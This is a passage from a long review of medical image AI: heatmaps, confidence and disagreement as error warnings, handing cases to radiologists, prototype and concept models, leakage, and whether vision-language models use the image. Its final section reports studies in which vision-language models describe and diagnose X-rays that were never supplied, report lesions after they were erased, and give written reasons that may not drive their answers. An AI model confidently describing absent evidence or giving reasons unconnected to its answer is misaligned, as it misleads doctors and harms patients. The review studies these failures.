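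The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Every image in the polyp study contained a visible polyp, and only its type was in question. If the heatmap highlighted the surrounding bowel instead, a doctor could see that the diagnosis may be wrong. But when a classifier reports a disease that isn't present on an X-ray, the doctor has no known location to compare with the heatmap.

The polyp result is still weak support for using heatmaps as warnings. About 93% of the polyps were premalignant, so calling every polyp premalignant would have been right more often than any of the four algorithms. Thijssen and colleagues had no external test and didn't check whether heatmaps and confidence together predicted errors better than confidence alone. They suggest that a doctor could move the endoscope and take another image when the heatmap misses the polyp. This would be easy to try, but they didn't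 test it, and a blurred image might cause both a misplaced heatmap and a wrong diagnosis.

### Confidence and its rivals

A network's own confidence has been hard to beat for some time as a warning that a diagnosis is wrong. In 2022, Bernhardt et al. compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* and found that none of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the simplest, which uses the network's output unchanged.

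More recent work has found small improvements. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image many times, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the score varies a lot, the decision is unstable. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) used 30 runs per chest X-ray. Confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC_f of 0.74, and adding the variation raised it to 0.77. All the images came from one institution. The 0.74 also covers unflagged findings, so it isn't comparable with the figures for flags in the table above.

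Hauke and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent that could either commit to a diagnosis or request further checks. For findings the classifier was less certain about, the agent committed to a wrong diagnosis 8.5% of the time when given the raw numbers and 2.7% of the time when given a yes-or-no warning computed from them. Part of the drop came from committing less often, since the agent requested checks on 84% of these findings with the warning and 66% with the raw numbers.

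Confidence can also fail badly as a warning. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma…* (2026) covers three networks that outline tumours on CT scans. In scans where the outline was completely wrong, average confidence was 0.41 to 0.46 for two of the networks but about 0.98 for the third, a transformer. A warning based on low confidence would have missed the third network's worst errors.

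Agreement across altered copies was poor at flagging wrong diagnoses in the three-site study, but mirroring was the only alteration tested, and the networks had also trained on mirrored X-rays. The method can do better with more varied copies. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared it with Monte Carlo dropout on four datasets, using the same number of runs for both, and found that altered copies detected errors better in all 24 comparisons. Those tests involved outlining structures, so the result may not carry over to diagnoses.

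Some developers go further and replace the original score with the average over the copies. They assume the average is close to the score the network would give the unaltered image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) found that this assumption fails systematically on small images of tissue, skin and blood cells, and that averaging can make a classifier less accurate. When disagreement between copies is used as a warning, the same failure can cause false alarms, because the alterations can change the network's output even if its original decision was sound.

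### Asking other models

A hospital usually can't look inside commercial software, but it can run other models on the same scan. Fang and colleagues trained five networks to detect brain bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 head scans.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

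Treating any disagreement among the six models as a warning would have caught 454 of the 592 errors, or 77%, but 65% of the warnings would have been false. The 138 errors that all six models shared were mostly very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. A shortcut present in all the models' training data could also produce shared errors, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't expose it.

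Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter rules for issuing a warning, and found that the value of warnings depends on how common bleeds are. When 5% of patients had a bleed, warnings about the product's flags improved accuracy by a relative 38%, with false warnings in 0.14% of cases. Warnings about its negative results improved accuracy by only 0.41%, with false warnings in 1.4% of cases.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

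Another kind of warning depends on whether the image resembles the training data, regardless of the diagnosis. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using microscope images, surgical videos and brain scans. In the harder cases, where the unfamiliar images looked fairly similar to the familiar ones, the classifier's confidence alone separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained to recognise instruments in gallbladder operations gave the label "grasper" with an average confidence of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

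*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such results follow from the design. A classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known labels, and that choice can be easy even for an image from outside the training distribution.

Methods that compare the network's internal numbers with those for the training images did better. The best had an average AUROC of 0.96, but it was tuned on examples of foreign images and responded mainly to differences in equipment and colour. It did much worse on a new type of cell from the same scanner. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors also tend to miss a subtle artefact if it doesn't resemble the part of the image that the classifier relies on, for example in colour.

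A classifier can also diagnose an unfamiliar image correctly. The convolutional network in the three-site study had a higher AUROC in Hanoi than at the NIH (0.893 against 0.829 for the same ten findings), perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have warned about every X-ray from Hanoi and none from the NIH, where 64% of the network's flags were false.

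### Handing the case to a person

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and the usual proposal is to let a person decide the uncertain cases. The best recent example is a Dutch breast screening study of 41,469 past mammogram examinations, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers used half of the examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test the result.

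The AI was certain about 38% of examinations. Its AUROC was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the others, so it distinguished cancers better when it was certain. The combined system would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for two radiologists reading every examination. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to need the radiologists. The researchers applied the rule to old examinations from one screening programme, so a trial would have to show whether it works as well in practice.

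People may have to read far more of the images themselves when a classifier is used on unfamiliar data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract had a sensitivity of only 41.7% on data from a new source. Keeping the most confident quarter of its decisions raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 64.6% to 79.8%, but left the other three quarters of the images for people to read.

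Developers can also train a model to choose which cases to hand over to a person. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that two such models deferred the right images when they deferred few, but chose less well once they deferred more than about 15% of cases for one model and 40% for the other. One seemed to have learned a shortcut for deferring, and small changes to its settings could make it defer every case.

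Any signal needs a threshold for triggering a warning, and setting it raises the same problem as setting the oedema threshold. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* studied a model in use at 73 sites in eight countries and concluded that setting the threshold requires examples of both successes and failures from the place where the model runs. Failures of a good model are rare and slow to find by hand, and they may need to be collected again after the model is updated.

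## Are models that are built to show their reasons more reliable?

Heatmaps and counterfactual images explain models that nobody designed to be readable. Some researchers would rather build models whose workings people can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), is the best-known argument for this approach.

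### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it in place of the original, so any post-hoc explanation must differ from the original somewhere. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are. Rudin concludes that the doctor can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

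A correct explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps of a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The heatmaps show where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. Rudin adds two practical objections. Doctors often have information about a patient that the model lacks, and they can't adjust the score for it without seeing what the score already includes. And when something goes wrong, developers have two models to debug instead of one.

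The remaining premise is that readable models need not be less accurate. Rudin finds that simple rules often match complex models in accuracy on tables of meaningful measurements. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. If all the premises are right, high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable in themselves.

Rudin's argument that an explanation agreeing with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time applies well to LIME, which imitates the network. It applies less well to a class activation map, whose values add up exactly to the score apart from a constant, or to occlusion, which measures a real change in the score. These maps are incomplete rather than wrong, so a better objection to them is Rudin's husky example, in which the maps for two different classes look nearly the same. Rudin's conclusion that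 interpretable models should be used instead also depends on those models being readable. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and the interpretable image models built so far are mostly deep networks with a readable last stage.

### Prototype networks

Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its edge, or margin. A sharp (circumscribed) margin suggests a harmless mass, and spikes running into the surrounding tissue (a spiculated margin) suggest cancer. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a network that names the margin type by comparing parts of the mass with stored examples. Rudin was a member of the team. The model works in six steps:

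1. Convolutional layers turn the cropped mammogram into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with 512 numbers at each.
2. The model holds 11 prototypes. Each is a list of 512 numbers copied from one position in a training image, so the software can display the patch it came from.
3. For each prototype and each position, the model calculates the squared distance *d* between the two lists and converts it to a similarity, *s* = ln((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 9 scores 0.1.
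4. It averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype.
5. A weighted sum of the 11 averages gives a score for each margin type (circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated).
6. The malignancy score is −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated, which a last formula converts to a probability.

The doctor sees the patch of the new image, the stored patch and their similarity. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these similarities are part of the calculation that produces the score.

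The model still learned shortcuts. The team first tried ProtoPNet, an ordinary prototype network, which was accurate but matched regions with no medical relevance. Only 51% of the pixels that best matched its prototypes lay on the mass. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin in 30 images, and the team added a penalty for matches elsewhere. With this and some smaller changes, the share rose to 94%. But each position in the grid is computed from a large part of the image, so a match on the mass may partly reflect something beside it.

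### Matches that people can't see

A doctor who reads "this patch looks like that patch" will assume that a person could see the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on prototype networks that identify birds. They added noise of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too faint to notice. The networks still named the right species, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before. The network compares patches using its internal numbers for them, and two patches can have nearly the same numbers without looking alike.

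The second experiment is closer to what happens in hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training images for half of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. The prototypes matched compressed test images of those species strongly, but the similarities dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The networks had learned compression as a cue, and the matching patches did not show this. Rudin wrote that an interpretable model would have exposed the word "portable" on X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues. It might have, because the word is visible in one place. But a prototype cannot display compression, just as a heatmap cannot show contrast.

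The displayed pair of patches is itself an explanation of a similarity score, and it can mislead much as a heatmap can. Hoffmann and colleagues showed striking examples of this but did not measure how often it happens. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype models on three public mammogram datasets. Their accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, but many prototypes were irrelevant, mixed several features or repeated one another. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey, lists the current fixes. Experts can outline lesions for training (as in the Barnett model), inspect the prototypes and switch off the bad ones, or give feedback during training. It is not yet known whether guidance that takes less expert effort, such as the text of reports,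 would prevent prototypes from capturing shortcuts. The survey suggests testing this with a marker planted in the images.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head, without taking measurements. Each participant judged 65 images alone, then with a prototype-based model's estimate, then with the estimate and its explanation, which paired regions of the image with similar regions in training images. At least a day passed between stages.

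The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. It fell further to 14.3 with the explanations, but that further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six people improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One of the people who improved most wrote that seeing the relevant area raised their "level of trust and understanding". Another participant lost interest in the algorithm, stopped looking at its estimates and did 4.4 days worse. People who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants' confidence rose slightly with explanations, but their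 trust in the model and reliance on it didn't change significantly.

With ten people, some of this spread is probably due to chance. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, so they may have found it hard to use an explanation based on visual resemblance.

### Concept models

A concept model first predicts named signs that doctors already use, then predicts the diagnosis from those signs alone, so the signs serve as its explanation. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade knee arthritis using 36,369 X-rays. One network estimates ten signs from the X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A second, much smaller network receives only those ten values, not the image, and gives a grade from 0 to 3.

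This design lets a doctor correct the model. Suppose the second step were simply

grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs,

with both signs on a scale from 0 to 3. The model reads narrowing as 1 and spurs as 3, and gives a grade of 1.8. The doctor sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets it to 0, and the grade becomes 0.6. With a heatmap, the doctor could only have noticed that the area was highlighted.

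Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Doctors also misjudge signs, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

There is some evidence that concepts protect against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. A concept such as wing colour occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor cue for it. The researchers don't expect every list of concepts to give this protection. In a hospital, it would fail for a sign that occurs mostly in images from one scanner.

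The signs a model reports also have to be right. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a newer system for the same kind of grading. When the researchers removed the evidence on joint space, the share of the most severe knees that the system graded correctly fell from 88% to 0%, so it relies heavily on a sign that radiologists also treat as central. But its grading of bone spurs agreed poorly with the human labels (average κ of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the values it shows a doctor are often wrong.

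### Extra information in the concept scores

The final grade may also depend on more than the named signs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same knee task with only one sign each. When they trained both steps together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 grades, depending on the sign. Predicting the grade from the sign's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. An estimate of a sign can't predict the grade better than the sign's true value does unless the estimate contains other information.

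Researchers call this leakage. It is possible because the true value is a whole number but the model's estimate is not. Suppose a knee has bone spurs of severity 2. The first network can output 1.9 if the arthritis looks mild overall and 2.1 if it looks severe. Both are close enough to 2 that the part of the loss for bone spurs barely penalizes them, and the second network can learn to use the difference. A doctor who sees "spurs: 2" does not know that the number also encodes how severe the arthritis looks overall.

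Leakage can also cause corrections to make a model's predictions worse. Koh and colleagues trained one model with very little weight on estimating the signs correctly, and replacing its estimates of the signs with the true values slightly increased its error.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that the first step's scores can carry extra information even when the two steps are trained separately, so that the first isn't trained to help predict the diagnosis. The researchers trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.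 A score for "is a 4" depends on how closely a digit resembles a 4, so it contains a good deal of information about the digit's shape. On X-rays, a score for joint narrowing could contain information about the scanner in the same way.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis *y*. The first term is the uncertainty for someone who knows only the yes-or-no concepts *c*, and the second is for someone who also knows the model's scores *ĉ*. Passing on only a yes or no for each concept therefore makes the leakage zero by this definition. Margeloiu and colleagues recommend a milder change, which is to train the second step on the true signs, so that it never learns to read the extra information. With one sign each,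 models trained this way did about as badly as the true sign allows, as they should.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak information in a broader sense. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture much about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a stricter goal, which is that a score should contain all the information about its concept and nothing more.

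Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between training images, so the labels no longer describe the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, on small everyday pictures, one widely used design failed this kind of test badly and the paper's new design passed.

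### Is accuracy lost?

The table compares readable models with ordinary networks trained on the same data. The breast results come from Barnett and colleagues, and the knee and bird results from Koh and colleagues.

| Task | Measure | Readable model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of a breast mass | AUROC | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Cancer in a breast mass | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Grade of knee arthritis | Typical error, in grades | 0.418 | 0.441 |
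| Species of bird | Share wrong | 19.9% | 17.5% |

Each breast test used fewer than 80 images, too few to detect a loss of several points. Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer on the same images reached 0.91. The knee and bird models had both steps trained together, which encourages leakage. When the steps were trained separately, the knee model's error was 0.435, still no worse than the ordinary network's, but the bird model got 24.0% wrong.

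The knee result supports Rudin, but the task was favourable because radiologists define the arthritis grade by signs like these, so the list leaves out little that matters. The margin of a breast mass, by contrast, isn't enough to tell whether it is cancer, and for many diagnoses nobody has a complete list of signs.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is then necessary. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with no deliberate leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts. The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised errors made after all the concepts had been set to their true values.

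That answers the worry about corrections well, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants a readable model so it can rule out shortcuts, because the model could encode a shortcut in the 500 numbers that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem with neural networks in general.

Readable parts don't make the whole model predictable either. In the Barnett model, a person can calculate the malignancy score by hand from the three margin scores, but not the margin scores from the mammogram, because a deep network with millions of weights produces them. The compressed bird images show that looking at an image can be a poor guide to what such a network will do.

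### Extracting readable features from existing models

Concept models need a list of signs and many labelled images. A newer approach searches for concepts that a large pretrained model has already learned. Such a model represents an image as a list of numbers, each of which may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. *SCALE* (2026) uses one on a model for tissue images, turning 1,536 numbers into 12,288. With *x* for the original list, *z* for the long one and *x̂* for the reconstruction,

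*z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Vz* + *c*,

and training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalizes every active entry, so the autoencoder represents each image with only a few. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, then stands for one recurring thing, such as a type of cell.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to two large models, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They report that ten features retain up to 87.8% of a model's AUROC for recognising anatomy, which in that case fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. Using all the features of that model's best autoencoder gave about 0.82. The settings with the most readable features generally did not perform best.

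A vision-language model described the 100 most coherent features of each model. In a separate run, it picked the right description out of five for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other. The wrong options described other features chosen at random, so many were probably easy to rule out. No medical expert checked the descriptions, and the study excluded scans showing disease, so it doesn't show whether such features capture signs of illness.

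Rudin's objection to imitations applies here too. The best reconstruction captured 94% of the variation in the original numbers, and a diagnosis could depend on the remaining 6%. A close reconstruction also doesn't show that the features mean anything. When Wesp and colleagues tried a network with random weights, some autoencoders reconstructed its numbers almost as well (up to 92%), though they were of little use for recognising anatomy.

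Results on chest X-rays are mixed. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse features of MedCLIP were more likely to have a single meaning than the model's raw numbers. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) tried to describe nearly all of the 16,384 features of MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) were good at predicting when the feature would be active, and 46% did worse than guessing. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw only text, so it may have missed features that depend on the image.

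A description of what a feature does is a guess until someone changes the feature and runs the model again. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened or suppressed single features while MAIRA-2 generated reports. Sometimes only the intended finding changed. In other cases, unrelated parts of the report also changed, or nothing changed.

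## Do written explanations reflect what is in the image?

A vision-language model can answer a question about an X-ray and write a paragraph giving reasons for its answer. Unlike a heatmap, the paragraph can name a finding, give its location and explain why it suggests a disease. But a model can write such a paragraph without using the image, and its answer may not depend on the reasons it gives.

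### How a model writes its reasons

An image encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the X-ray into a series of tokens. A further layer converts these into the kind of numbers that a language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens and the question together, and writes its response one word (or piece of a word) at a time. With *V* for the image, *Q* for the question and *w* for the words, the probability of a response is

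P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁ | *V*, *Q*) × P(*w*₂ | *V*, *Q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *V*, *Q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Under the formula, each word can depend on the image, the question and the previous words, but it doesn't have to depend on the image. A model trained on thousands of reports can continue "the heart is" with "normal in size" simply because most reports do.

If a model writes its diagnosis before its reasons, those reasons can't have caused the diagnosis. If it writes the reasons first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, they can influence the diagnosis. But the model may still derive its answer from the question without using the reasons, and the text can look the same whether it used them or not.

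### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray", without attaching any image. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

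GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that didn't exist, and Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan. When asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. When asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image, Gemini-3-Pro gave diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than normal results.

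The prompt for that last experiment falsely stated that the message had one attachment. Without such a statement, the companies' chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces used in the study, but the mirages returned when the statement was included. Hospital software that reports an attachment after a failed upload could therefore produce a diagnosis instead of an error message.

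The models also lose less accuracy without the images than one would expect. The table shows results on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine). Random guessing among five options would score 20%.

| Model | MicroVQA, with images | MicroVQA, without | MedXpertQA-MM, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
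| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Asadi and colleagues report that, without the images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. They also state that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro's figures in the table don't fit this claim, since the images added slightly more than half of its accuracy on both sets. So the models do use images, but a high score doesn't show how much they use them.

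In the most extreme result, researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model took first place on the benchmark's held-out test, ahead of much larger vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. This is mainly a fault in the benchmark, whose wording gives away many answers to a model trained on it. But it also shows that a model can write a convincing explanation for an answer about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray.

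The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if it had an image exploits patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. But the request to guess also asked for a written reason, which could have contributed to the drop. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without the image to find questions that don't need it. Whatever caused the drop, this check will miss some of those questions.

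### Covering, swapping and erasing the evidence

A model that invents findings when it has no image might still use an image when it gets one. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *CheXthought*. They first collected 103,592 spoken accounts from 501 radiologists and trainees, who described their reasoning about chest X-rays while using a cursor to trace where they were looking. They then trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one on the reasoning alone and one on the reasoning and the traced regions.

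With no image, the original Qwen model, both versions trained on human reasoning, and Google's MedGemma 1.5 reported disease every time. The researchers then blacked out the part of the X-ray that showed each finding. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the finding in 47.4% of cases, the original Qwen model in 19.6%, and the trained versions in 6% and 4%. Training on human reasoning apparently made the models depend more on the relevant region, but it didn't stop them from reporting disease without an image. The original Qwen model may depend on that region less than its 19.6% suggests, because it may miss many findings even when they are visible. In another test, it correctly identified the disease in only 4.3% of abnormal X-rays.

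Another test is to swap the X-ray for one from a patient for whom the correct answer is the opposite. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with five open vision-language models in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, whatever the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. The other three (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B) responded to the image, but changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers when they should have changed all of them.

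Some of that failure comes from misreading the image. A classifier that received only the image, and so couldn't rely on the question's wording, changed its answer only 59.5% of the time. Results from a text-only model cast more doubt on benchmark scores. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, answered 55.3% of all 2,548 questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med (47.9%) or Mistral (46.6%). Always answering no would have scored 52.0%.

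Newer commercial models do better on blank images but not on erased findings. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine of these models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Software replaced each lesion with a realistic filling. As a control, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone, so that a model couldn't succeed just by noticing an edit.

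The nine models correctly reported 83% to 89% of lesions in the original images. With the lesion gone, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of images. None reported anything on plain grey images. This doesn't exactly repeat the mirage test, which used missing images rather than grey ones, but it suggests that the crudest form of the problem has lessened.

Erasing a lesion can leave traces or secondary signs of it, which would make "yes" a reasonable answer. Specialists therefore examined 36 of the erased images and judged 20 to be free of the finding. On those 20, the models still reported it 43% of the time. With so few images, the true rate could be from about 32% to 56%, but incomplete erasure evidently doesn't explain all of the "yes" answers.

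### Why training allows a model to ignore the image

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training loss. Suppose a training set pairs the question "Is there fluid around the lung?" with 100 X-rays, and the answer is yes for 95 of them. A model that reads every image perfectly can reach a cross-entropy loss of 0, while one that ignores the images and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20. If only 50 answers were yes, the lowest average loss a model could reach without using the images would be 0.69. The better the question predicts the answer, the less a model can lower its loss by using the image.

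In general, with *A* for the answer and *H* for the remaining uncertainty, the difference between the best model that ignores the image and the best model that uses it is

loss without image − loss with image = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*).

This is the information the image adds once the question is known. If it is close to zero, the two models have almost the same loss.

Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training never includes blank or mismatched images, so it doesn't correct what a model would write about them. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. That image would often show disease, because people tend to publish and ask about noteworthy images. This would explain the alarming mirages, but it is an assumption about the models' behaviour that they didn't test directly.

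The researchers' remedy has two stages. The first trains the layer between the image encoder and the language model to match a question with its correct image rather than with other images. The second shows the language model each question four times, with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image from another field. The model has to answer when the image is correct and decline in the other three cases. The researchers ran this training 15 times on ten open models. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. After training, this fell to 3% to 18%.

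These are the averages over four training runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image shown with the question | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The remaining errors are the ones a hospital would worry about most, such as answering a question about one patient from another patient's X-ray. The share of valid questions that the model declined also varied widely, reaching 44% in the worst of the 15 runs.

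Further experiments support the explanation about missing examples more than the one about the loss. Training on correct images alone raised the rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. Adding unanswerable questions about valid images lowered it only to 77%, so practice in refusing wasn't enough. Adding blank and wrong images brought it down to 6%. The researchers also trained a model with the contrast loss taken directly from their theory. This loss should penalize ignoring the image, but the rate stayed near its original level.

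Gurram and colleagues tried a related remedy, training a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. After training, it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and still found 84.9% of real ones. But it did no better than before on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp. Success on edited images is therefore weak evidence that a model will read ordinary ones correctly. A variant that also trained on unedited images did better on such pairs from a hospital not included in its training data.

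### Does the answer follow from the stated reasons?

Even if a model uses the image, its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position, Not Provenance* by editing the reasons. Suppose a model writes that the heart appears enlarged and answers yes to "Is the heart enlarged?". The researchers change the text to say that the heart is normal in size, then have the model answer again from the same image. If the answer depends on the written reasons, it should change to no.

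The researchers tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on 1,000 questions each and counted how often the answer to a yes-or-no question changed as the edit implied. When they put the edited text in the prompt under the label "Evidence", LLaVA-Med's answers changed this way 33.3% of the time and MedGemma's 55.9%. When they inserted the same text as the start of the model's own response, leaving only the answer to generate, the figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing its medical content altered few answers, so the models were responding to the content.

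By this second test, both models' answers usually depend on the reasons they write. This is better than many critics would expect, but only partly reassuring, because the models followed the edited text even though the image hadn't changed. LLaVA-Med's reasons also averaged only 11 words and were often little more than the answer in sentence form, so agreement between the two shows little about longer reasoning.

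Edits that swapped left and right had much less effect than edits about whether a finding was present. In the second test, LLaVA-Med followed 17% of the left-right edits and MedGemma 47%, compared with 86% and 74% for edits about presence. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but a doctor shouldn't assume that the answer is based on the side named in the text.

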